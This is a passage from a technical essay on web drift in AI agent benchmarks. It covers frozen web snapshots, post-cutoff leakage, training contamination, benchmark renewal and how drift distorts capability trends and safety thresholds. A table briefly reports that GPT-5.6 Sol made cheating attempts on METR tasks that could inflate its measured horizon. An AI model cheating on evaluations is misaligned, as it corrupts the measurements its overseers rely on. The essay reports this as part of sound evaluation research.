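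The evaluator has to decide what happens when an agent makes a request that has no match in the recording. Returning an error penalizes agents that work differently from the recorded ones, and newer agents are more likely to do so. Sending the request to the live service reintroduces drift. Returning the stored reply to the most similar request can give the agent wrong information. Recording several different agents makes unmatched requests less common but does not eliminate them.

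### Date-limited search

Date-limited search leaves the web live but hides results dated after a chosen day. It requires no storage, so it is the cheapest of the five methods. Xian and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used it in their experiments.

Limiting a search by date is the least complete way to freeze the web. A date limit can't restore a page that has disappeared, and a page with an old date may contain new text. The order of results also reflects what people know today. If a paper from 2023 became famous in 2025, a search limited to 2023 may rank it first, although few people would have noticed it at the time. Published papers suit this method better than most pages because they have clear dates, but the evaluator needs to make sure the agent gets the version from before the cutoff.

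Date limits are more dependable on stored pages than on the live web. The FineWeb dataset draws on 96 crawls made between 2013 and 2024. An evaluator could index several of these crawls separately and run the same agent on each, producing scores for the web at several dates within a week. The differences between scores would not measure drift alone, because they would also reflect which pages each crawl happened to include.

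### Packages, datasets and model files

Research and coding agents read web pages and also download software, data and models. If an evaluator freezes only the pages, an agent on PostTrainBench could read a 2026 guide to a training package and then install the 2027 version. The new version might be faster, or it might no longer accept the commands in the guide.

An agent that installs a package by name usually gets the latest version. The evaluator prevents this by pinning, which means recording the exact version and checksum of the package and of every other package it needs. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. The evaluator should also keep copies of the files, because their owners may delete them. A container image, which stores an operating system and its installed software as one unit, can hold everything the agent has at the start.

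If the agent is allowed to install more software during the run, the evaluator can set up a private copy of the public package index. The Python Package Index records when each file was uploaded, so the private copy can offer only files uploaded before a chosen date.

Models and datasets need to be frozen too. Hugging Face gives each version its own identifier, but a request that gives only the name of a model or dataset normally returns the latest version. Storage is manageable for a small set of models. At two bytes per parameter, the four small models in PostTrainBench take up about 25 gigabytes. A hundred models with an average of ten billion parameters would need about two terabytes.

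Deciding what to store is harder. An agent can choose only from the datasets the evaluator kept, and finding good data is a large part of the work on PostTrainBench. If the evaluator keeps only what earlier agents used, a newer agent cannot show that it makes better choices. A fairer selection would also include the most downloaded models and datasets of the relevant types on the snapshot date, up to a stated size. The evaluator should publish the list so others can see what was available.

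Some resources can't be stored. For instance, an agent may use a hosted model to write training examples, but only the provider has that model's files. The evaluator then has to block the service or accept that it may change.

### Should tests use the live web?

The main argument for live testing is that people use agents on the live web. Sites go down or block automated visitors, and pages contradict each other because some are out of date. A good agent retries a failed request, notices an old date or finds the same fact elsewhere. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable copy gives an agent little opportunity to do any of this. They also warn that tests on an archive may not reward a new approach, because a more capable agent may look for pages that nobody stored.

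Supporters of frozen testing reply that the live web doesn't test these skills fairly. One agent may run while an important site is down and another after the site is back up. Ning and colleagues argue that agents need to use the same search service for differences in their scores to reflect the models rather than their access to evidence.

Evaluators can also add difficulties to a frozen copy on purpose. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 research tasks, each with its own small collection of pages. Some pages support the answer, some are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate, and others are only loosely related to the subject. Each collection comes in five sizes, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The larger versions keep the same supporting pages and add more misleading and irrelevant material. Evaluators can therefore measure how well an agent copes with bad information,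 which nobody can control on the live web. They could similarly imitate unreliable sites by making the same 5% of pages fail to open for every agent.

The published comparisons between live and frozen tests support part of each argument.

| Comparison | Change in score from live to frozen | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research Bench, 11 models | −3.2 points on average | 5 of 55 pairs reversed, 1 tied |
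| DeepResearchGym, 5 systems | +3.3 points on average | 1 of 10 pairs reversed |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 only | −4.0 points with BM25, +10.2 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Not applicable |

Frozen tests mostly preserve rankings, so they are suitable for comparing models. They are much less reliable for predicting how well an agent will do on the live web, where its score may be higher or lower depending on the collection and the search engine.

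If agents differed greatly in how well they cope with the live web, freezing it should have changed the rankings more. But these comparisons are a weak test of that ability. In Deep Research Bench, the live agents could only search and read, and a commercial service helped them open pages that are hard to download. Agents that log in to sites and fill in forms face more obstacles. The models in all three comparisons also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

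Some laboratories have moved away from the live internet for safety reasons. In October 2026, Anthropic cut internet access for its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The same month, Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave its most advanced models a stored version of the web during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes containing models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research. Anyone comparing a laboratory's internal scores from before and after such a change needs to know which version of the web the agents used.

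Evaluators who can still use the live web can learn more from an anchor model by running it on both the live web and a snapshot at each date. Suppose a hosted anchor scores 42% on the live web and 40% on the snapshot, and a year later it scores 47% and 41%. The snapshot has not changed, so the one-point rise there must come from chance or a change in the model. The gap between live and frozen scores has grown from 2 points to 6, which suggests a drift of +4 points instead of the +5 that the live scores alone would give.

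This correction assumes that any change in the model affects both scores equally. It also makes the estimate less precise, because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two. It is therefore worth making only for a hosted model that the provider may have changed. For an open-weight model that the evaluator has stored, the live scores are enough.

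## Checking and renewing a frozen web

A frozen copy of the web prevents drift in an unchanged agent's score, but that score can still be misleading. The copy may lack pages that some agents need, or include material written after its date. Newer models may also have learned the answers to the tasks in training. Evaluators can test for all three problems, and the last one eventually requires replacing the copy.

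### Missing pages

A frozen copy of the web built from one agent's searches favors agents that search the way that agent does. If an evaluator stores only the pages that model A opened, model B will often look for pages that are missing from the copy.

These gaps may not produce error messages, since an archive such as RetroSearch just returns a shorter list of results. Evaluators should log every dropped result and failed page request, then calculate for each model the share of wanted pages that the copy lacked. If the copy lacked 720 of the 6,000 pages that model A's searches and requests pointed to, and 1,500 of 6,000 for model B, the miss rates are 12% and 25%. Only pages that existed on the snapshot date should count, because the copy is supposed to leave out later ones.

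A high miss rate does not prove that a model's score suffered, since the missing pages may have been useless. To test whether the frozen copy gives model A an unfair advantage, an evaluator can remove the pages that only A's searches contributed and run every model again. If A's score falls by eight points, for example, and the other scores barely change, the copy favored A.

Missing pages probably hurt some models more than others. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a test in which agents forecast events. The agents can use an archive of about 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, a live search that screens out later pages, or both. Comparing an agent's results with the archive alone to its results with both sources shows how much it loses when it cannot reach other sites. Across eight models, the number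 of pages read per question and the gain from searching had a correlation of 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained little, so gaps in an archive would also have little effect on it.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested an extreme case by stripping the BrowseComp-Plus collection of every document that supported an answer and leaving the distracting ones. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

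| Model | No search | Search without the supporting documents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | −36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | −23.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | −13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | −15.5 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | −13.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | −16.9 |

All six models did worse with this search tool than with no search. They abandoned correct answers from memory when they could not confirm them. A missing page can therefore make an agent fail a question it would have answered correctly without searching. MiniMax M2.5 led by 19 points without search but trailed GLM 5.1 with it. A real snapshot would lack only some of the evidence, so its effects should be smaller.

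An evaluator can check a new copy of the web most directly by running several models on both the copy and the live web on the day the copy is finished. The live web has had almost no time to change, so a gap between a model's two scores comes from the copy or from chance.

A gap that is the same for every model doesn't affect comparisons between them. But if model A loses two points on the copy and model B loses nine, the copy puts B at a seven-point disadvantage. With 200 tasks, five runs in each setting and the same variation between runs as in the earlier worked example, each gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 2. A seven-point difference would then be clear evidence of a problem, while a three-point difference could easily be chance.

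### Material from after the cutoff

Leaks from after the snapshot date are easiest to see in forecasting tests. In these tests, the agent forecasts events whose outcomes are now known, but it may read only material from before a cutoff date, so any page that gives the outcome must be a leak. Many of these tests use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

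El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked Google's date filter on 393 such questions. They retrieved about 100 pages per question and had a language model look for later information. A third of the pages contained some. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly hinted at the outcome, and for 41% at least one page stated it. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The leaks came about in four ways:

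- Someone updated the page. A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
- The page had newer material around the article. A 2016 story carried a link to news of a December 2023 missile launch.
- The date was wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Something was missing. A timeline of US–Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether one would start by 2024.

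To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with about 74 clean pages per question, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strongly. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary test, because they chose questions for which at least one page stated the answer, and they gave the model the leaked pages alone, whereas a real search would mix them with clean ones.

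Leakage was more common for older cutoffs. Among Google's results, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. The questions differed from year to year, but the likely reason is that older pages have had more time to change. If so, date-limited search on the live web has its own score drift, because an unchanged agent with an unchanged cutoff will see more material from after the cutoff each year, while leaks in stored pages stay the same. *FutureSim* (2026), another forecasting test, chose a stored collection of 7.36 million news articles after finding problems with Brave Search's date filter.

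Even when pages are stored, the order of search results can leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. RetroSearch has the same weakness because it uses Google's current ranking. FABench avoids it by ranking its archive with BM25 and counting words only in documents from before the cutoff. However, keyword search finds less, as the BrowseComp-Plus results in the previous section showed.

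Some evaluators have a language model screen live pages one by one. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why checking a page's date is not enough to exclude later information. A Yahoo Finance page of past share prices keeps the same address and date in the search index while its table grows every day. With their filter, the scores of five models fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Most of that fall probably comes from removing leakage, but some may come from blocking useful pages by mistake. The filter is given the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues point out that it once withheld a legitimate forecast because it matched the outcome.

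FABench's reviewer works without the question or its answer. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, including pages whose timing was unclear. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14 leaks (0.5%) that the usual review had let through. Strict screening reduces leakage but leaves more pages missing, so evaluators who screen pages need to repeat the coverage tests afterward.

Perplexity sells a different product with a similar name, Time Machine, which returns stored pages from a chosen date up to 365 days back. According to AI in Testing Daily's *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (2026), Perplexity reported a score of 0.94 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket with live search and 0.77 with Time Machine, with leakage below 0.5%. These are the vendor's own figures. Either blocked leaks or missing pages could cause the 17-point drop, so it does not show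 how well the product works.

Even a leakage rate of 0.5% can affect many questions. If that rate is the share of pages that leak, and leaks are independent, an agent that sees 100 pages per question has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%, chance of seeing at least one leak on a given question. With 20 pages, the chance is about 10%.

A partial leak can also have a large effect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way toward the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the squared error falls by

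1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

of its original value. Moving halfway to the truth removes 75% of the squared error, and moving 30% of the way removes 51%. Zhang and Stadie derived this for information that a model learned in training, but the arithmetic is the same for a leaked page.

Evaluators whose tasks are not forecasts can add forecasting questions as a leak test. For example, they can write 60 questions about events after the snapshot date, with answers that are hard to guess, and give them to an agent that can search the copy. The agent's model should have been released before the snapshot date, because a model cannot have learned about events after its release, whereas Paleka and colleagues warn that stated training cutoffs are not guarantees. If the agent gets none of the 60 right, the true rate of successful leaks is probably below 5%. Evaluators can also search the stored text for names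 that did not exist on the snapshot date, such as those of later models and software versions.

Clean pages are not enough if the model itself learned about later events in training. FutureSearch had to consider this for Bench to the Future 3, a set of 2,386 forecasting questions with a frozen collection of pages. The questions date from late April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5, whose training data run to May 2026, had a Brier-type score of 0.120, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8's 0.132. FutureSearch looked for signs that Opus 5 knew the outcomes:

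- It asked about five events of May 2026, such as the Kentucky Derby. Opus 5 got none right, and its recall seemed to fade around March.
- It compared Opus 5's lead on questions from different dates. The lead was no larger for questions close to the end of its training.
- It counted near-certain forecasts. Opus 5 made fewer than most of the other models.
- It read the records of Opus 5's largest wins. The sources that mattered all predated the questions.

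FutureSearch concluded that Opus 5 had not learned the outcomes but might have searched better because it knew more about the news of that spring. Zhang and Stadie show that scores alone cannot distinguish these two advantages. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after training ended, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four still did better on the older half of their questions, probably because models know more about the period just before their training ends. Evaluators usually take this pattern as a sign of leakage.

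A second model that cannot know the outcomes can help separate leakage from other causes of worse scores on later questions. Suppose the audited model's Brier score worsens from 0.14 on questions that resolved before its training cutoff to 0.20 on later ones, while the second model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.21. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two increases, 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. This works only if the two models' legitimate knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instead splits a model's explanation into separate claims and dates each one.

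### Models that already know the answers

A snapshot holds the searchable web w constant in Y(m, w), but each new model m learns from a later version of the web. The tasks then become easier for newer models, even if those models are no better at research. An anchor model cannot be used to detect this problem, because its memory never changes. Its score on the snapshot can stay level for years while the test loses its value for comparing new models.

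*LiveBrowseComp* measured how much models already know by giving six of them four established tests, including BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, without any tools. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of four attempts ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. With search, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same on BrowseComp, at 73.0% and 69.8%. MiniMax reached 44.5% from memory and gained 28.5 points from search, while DeepSeek reached only 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points.

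The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, all eleven models in the main comparison scored below 2%. With search, they scored 28.0–43.2%, compared with 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp, an average fall of 29 points. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard for someone who does not already know the answers.

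The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 scored 16.6 points higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp but 3.7 points lower on the new questions. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new test was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only eleven models, the difference between the two correlations doesn't mean much by itself.

Knowledge from training can also change what a research task measures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a method for training language models. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose training predated the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement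 after an adjustment for the method's slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, and it searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up. The same task tested invention in the two older models and largely the ability to carry out a known idea in the newer two. No snapshot could have prevented this, because the agents had no web access. Knowing the method helped but did not make the task easy, since the newer models still fell short of SDPO's full improvement.

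To check for ageing, evaluators can run each new model on the tasks with and without search and report both scores. If the score without search rises from 5% for last year's models to 30% for this year's, the test has become much less useful for measuring research. Removing the questions that any model can answer from memory helps, but it leaves a smaller and probably harder test. It also leaves in questions where a model remembers only part of what it needs, such as the name of a useful dataset. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of the agents' searches began from ideas in the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved material.

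Whether this knowledge should count depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing a research assistant may be glad that it already knows the literature, but measuring how well agents discover new things requires tasks the models have not learned about.

### Replacing an old copy

Some tests need replacing sooner than others. Claude Opus 5's training data reached the dates of the Bench to the Future 3 questions within weeks, so a forecasting test may need new questions several times a year. SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months, from August 2024, when OpenAI helped publish it, to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives both flawed tests and answers that models had learned as reasons. For web research tasks, a reasonable compromise is to plan a new copy every year and build it sooner if scores without search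 climb quickly.

A new copy of the web does not fix ageing if the tasks stay the same, because models still remember the old answers. Evaluators have to renew both:

1. Build the new copy from the searches of several companies' models and from general web crawls, then test it for missing pages and leaks.
2. Write new tasks that depend on recent material, and check that current models fail them without search.
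3. In the same week, run a panel of models on the old tasks with the old copy, the old tasks with the new copy, and the new tasks with the new copy.
4. Publish every panel score, the formula that links the two tests, its margin of error and the range of scores it covers.
5. Run the next two or three major models on both tests to check the link.
6. Stop publishing scores from the old test, but keep its files so that others can repeat the work.

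The middle setting in step 3 separates the effect of the newer web copy from the effect of the new tasks. If the panel averages 62% on the old tasks with the old copy, 65% on the old tasks with the new copy, and 36% on the new tasks, then the newer copy raised the score by 3 points and the change of tasks lowered it by 29.

The panel needs several models because the drop in score can vary widely from model to model. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 14 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, and Seed 2.0 scored 36 points lower. The drops for all eleven models have a standard deviation of 6 points, so the average drop would have a standard error of 3 points with a panel of four and 2 points with a panel of nine. A larger panel makes the average more precise, but a single model's converted score would still be off by about 6 points. Including some models from before the old test's release would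 show how much of the variation comes from memory.

The panel runs should take a week, or ten days at most. Both copies are frozen, so the only reason for the time limit is that hosted models may change during the runs. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues found, 0.86 changes per service per year, the chance that at least one of six hosted models changes is 9% within a week and 72% within three months. Ten days is realistic, since FutureSearch ran every configuration on about 600 forecasting questions in that time. The checks in step 5 will take several more months, depending on when new models come out.

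Model fees for question-answering tasks are modest. FutureSearch lists costs for the current version of Deep Research Bench, which has 169 tasks. A task costs $0.12 with o3 and $0.53 with Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting. Running those two models plus Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 would cost $2.19 per task. Running all six models five times on 169 tasks in each of the three settings would cost about $5,600.

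Training tasks cost more. One round of PostTrainBench takes 280 hours on an H100, so running six models for three rounds on each of two copies would take 10,080 hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that is about $25,000 before model fees. Finishing in a week would require 60 H100s.

Writing new questions may cost more than running the models. *LiveBrowseComp* kept a question only if three people each spent at least 30 minutes on it without finding the answer. For the 335 questions that passed, this check alone took more than 500 hours of work.

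## What drift does to capability trends

If each model is tested on its release day, a chart of the scores reflects both score drift and progress in models, so its slope can misstate how fast models are improving. The size of the error depends on how much the tasks rely on the web and on what else the evaluators keep the same.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and gave them to models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model they fitted

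P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months (95% interval 166 to 240 days). In a note from March 2026, METR explains that it fits each model separately. The formula has no term for the date of a run, so if a better web raises P, the model's horizon rises too.

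Only tasks with internet access can drift in this way. *Implementation*, METR's guide for task writers, describes internet access as a permission set in each task's code. Some tasks use it to look things up, such as a one-minute task that asks for a fact from Wikipedia. Others grant full access because the agent needs the internet to reach a graphics processor on a second machine, even if the task's instructions never mention the web.

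METR does not appear to publish the number of tasks with internet access. Most of these tasks probably depend little on the web, because METR designs them to be self-contained and usually supplies the code, data and documentation, so drift should be smaller than on PostTrainBench. It may still matter for the strongest models, whose time horizons depend on a few long tasks. In one eight-hour task, the agent has to turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a chatbot. A new public dataset could make that easier for an agent that can download it.

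Drift can have added little to the early part of METR's trend line, because the oldest models ran on a much later web than their release dates suggest. GPT-2 came out in 2019, but METR tested it years later, partly on short tasks written to measure models from before 2023. OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues ran the closest available versions and plotted them at the original release dates.

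Since then, METR has added new models one at a time, often within weeks of release. The update log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists these additions and a correction to the method, but no scheduled reruns of old models. METR made the 14 re-estimates of January 2026 because it had revised the tasks. Among the newer models, those released later were also tested on a later version of the web, so drift could accumulate in the recent part of the trend line.

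Other conditions also vary between models. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. It also changes the token budget, and in November 2025 it gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget at that time. Several choices in the analysis can have a larger effect on a horizon than a year of plausible drift would.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
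|---|---|
| Count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts as successes instead of failures | From 11.3 hours to over 270 hours |
| Leave out public tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 | From 12.0 hours to 7.2 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve, for recent models | Up to 35% lower |
| Correct a mistake in the fitting method, for recent models | Up to 20% lower |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 28% higher |

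METR (2026) reports the result for GPT-5.6 Sol but considers none of its estimates for that model robust. It also regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so web drift is a secondary concern at the top of the chart.

An error that affects every model equally does not change the slope. Removing the seven faulty tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon for a similar reason: a lucky choice of tasks raises every model's horizon. Drift does not cancel out this way because it grows with the date of the run, and the interval of 166 to 240 days does not account for it.

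Comparing results on public and private tasks could help detect leaked solutions. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, some with published solutions. Removing the public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5–10% but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, mainly because it did very well on the public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at optimization and that a few tasks strongly affect its score. If an unchanged model's horizon rose over a year on the public tasks but not on the private ones, leaked solutions would be a more likely cause.

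### Epoch's index and live leaderboards

Epoch AI's capabilities index assigns each benchmark a single difficulty that stays fixed over time, so it counts score drift on a live-web benchmark as model progress.

Drift probably has a small effect on the index. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, index scores rose by about 0.44 a year. If live-web benchmarks became 0.1 easier each year and supplied a fifth of each model's results, drift would add roughly 0.02 a year, or about 5% of that rise. For a new model with results only from live-web benchmarks, drift would add the full 0.1, or 23% of a year's progress. The risk of distortion is therefore greatest for models with few results, most of them from agent benchmarks.

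Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* chart uses figures directly from METR, so its agreement with METR's own chart is not independent evidence of the trend.

Live leaderboards, which add new models to an existing table, differ in what they keep constant. On PostTrainBench, the instructions and some of the grading have changed along with the web. Its rise from 9.9% to 23.2% in under six months is more susceptible to drift than METR's trend because its tasks depend more on the web.

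Benchmarks tend to be replaced quickly, which limits how much drift can build up. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) lists SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and METR's tasks among those that gained successors within two years. But each replacement breaks the series of scores, and anyone who joins the old series to the new one has to account for drift and the change of tasks at the same time.

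### Correcting a growth rate

Suppose a chart of release-day results shows a horizon that doubles every 4 months. It grows 2³ = 8-fold in a year. An evaluator then reruns a model from the start of that year and finds that its horizon has grown 1.3-fold, from 60 to 78 minutes, with no change except the web. These figures are invented. If the web helped the newer models equally, the growth that comes from better models is

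8 / 1.3 ≈ 6.2-fold,

and the corrected doubling time is

12 / log₂(8/1.3) ≈ 4.6 months.

The same drift distorts a slow trend more than a fast one. A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold in a year. Dividing by 1.3 to correct for drift leaves 2.5-fold growth and a doubling time of 9.0 months. The correction therefore adds two months to the doubling time, compared with about two weeks for the faster trend.

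A 1.3-fold change in horizon is hard to detect. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 30 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope β of about 0.82. With that slope, a 1.3-fold longer horizon raises the chance of passing a 162-minute task from 50% to only 55%, and the change is smaller for much shorter or longer tasks. With 200 tasks, as in the earlier rerun example, detecting a 5-point change would take several runs at each date.

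Uncertainty about drift makes the trend more uncertain. If the rerun gives a factor of 1.3 with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.7, the corrected doubling time could be from 4.0 to 5.4 months, before adding the uncertainty in the original trend.

Newer models may also gain more from the web than the anchor did. To find the growth rate on the old web, the evaluator has to divide by the new model's gain. The evaluator can measure that gain directly only by running the model on a snapshot. The table holds observed growth at 8-fold.

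| New model's gain from a year of web changes | Growth on the old web | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9-fold (the web made tasks harder) | 8.9-fold | 3.8 months |
| 1.0-fold | 8.0-fold | 4.0 months |
| 1.3-fold | 6.2-fold | 4.6 months |
| 1.6-fold | 5.0-fold | 5.2 months |
| 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold | 6.0 months |

If the old model gained 1.3-fold from web drift and the new one 1.6-fold, model progress was 6.2-fold measured on the new web and 5.0-fold measured on the old one. Anyone charting a corrected growth rate should therefore specify which web it refers to.

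AI progress can appear to accelerate if the newest model's gain from changes to the web grows each year. Suppose that models improve 5-fold every year on any fixed version of the web, but the newest model's gain from that year's web changes rises from 1.1-fold in the first year to 1.6-fold in the second. Results measured on each model's release day would then grow 5.5-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, and the doubling time would appear to fall from 4.9 to 4.0 months.

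METR's reports give a doubling time of 7 months for the whole period and 4 months for the more recent trend. For drift to explain the whole difference, changes to the web would have to multiply horizons by an extra factor of about 2.4 a year in the recent period, compared with before. That is implausible for tasks that are mostly self-contained, although drift might explain a small part of the difference.

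### When drift belongs in the figure

A safety assessment of a released model should not correct its score for drift, because assessors need to know how the model performs on today's web. Drift can also determine when a model needs retesting.

Suppose a developer treats a horizon of 20 hours as a danger threshold and releases a model that measures 16 hours. If the web lengthens the model's horizon 1.3-fold a year, it will cross the threshold after

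ln(20/16) / ln(1.3) ≈ 0.85 years,

or about ten months, without any further training. Better scaffolds would bring the date forward. The developer can use this calculation to set a date for the next test, leaving a margin because both the horizon and the drift are uncertain.

A safety test should use the best scaffold, packages and tools that a user could obtain on the day of the test, whereas an anchor run keeps the original scaffold. Running the model both ways lets the developer see how much of any increase in score comes from changes to the web and how much from better software around the model.

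Testing only before a release misses this kind of change. Some policies have set calendar intervals for testing. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both intervals concern methods of using or training a model. New material on the web would affect the results only if the tests gave the model access to it.

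Forecasts of what future models will be able to do on the future web should also include drift. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended the past trend in the time horizons of OpenAI's models by six months. METR allowed for uncertainty in both the growth rate and the starting horizon, and assumed that OpenAI might have had a similar model internally 60 days earlier. The high end of the forecast was a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. Removing past drift would have made the forecast lower and less cautious.

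The trend can even influence how evaluators judge a single model. In June 2026, METR could not get a reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It therefore judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

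### Moving comparison groups

Some safety thresholds concern uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group without the model, and the tools that group uses also change over time.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, measures biological and chemical risks against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what those tools provide. Suppose that 10% of novices could complete a harmful task with 2021 tools, 25% can with today's web and older AI models, and 30% can with a new model. The new model adds 20 points over the 2021 baseline but only 5 over what is already available. If every new model were compared with its predecessor, each could seem to add little while the total risk kept rising. The 5-point figure is still useful for deciding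 whether withholding the new model would make much difference.

A comparison with 2021 becomes harder to run each year. A snapshot can restore old pages and software, but the people in the comparison group still know what they have learned since then. METR's definition of automated AI research has a similar problem because it refers to a tenfold speedup over researchers with no AI assistance, who are becoming hard to find.

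METR has already run into this problem in its trials with software developers. An earlier trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer data suggest that later models speed developers up, but the method no longer gives reliable estimates. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to measure.

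A trial understates the benefit of AI when developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and does nothing for the rest, so the average falls from 2 hours to 1.5, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial includes only 20 of those and the 50 others. The average with AI is then 1.71 hours, and the measured saving falls to 14%. As AI improves and people withhold more work, repeated trials could show no progress even while the real benefit grows.

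METR's time horizons are also based on human comparisons. Suppose a task took people four hours in 2024 and a new software package reduces that to two. If the same package lets an agent pass the task in half of its attempts, the agent appears to have a four-hour horizon by the 2024 timing and a two-hour horizon by today's. Keeping the old timing preserves the scale, but the horizon then no longer describes how long people currently take. Timing new tasks with today's tools describes current working time but changes the scale, because those tasks get shorter times than they would have had in 2024. METR allowed the people it timed on its eight-hour research tasks to use AI tools, so this part of the scale already reflects the AI of that period.

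### One-off tests in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues use the term open-world evaluation for a long, realistic task that an agent attempts once or a few times, often involving live services and real people. Evaluators study the logs closely and may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. The group runs such evaluations regularly through its project, CRUX.

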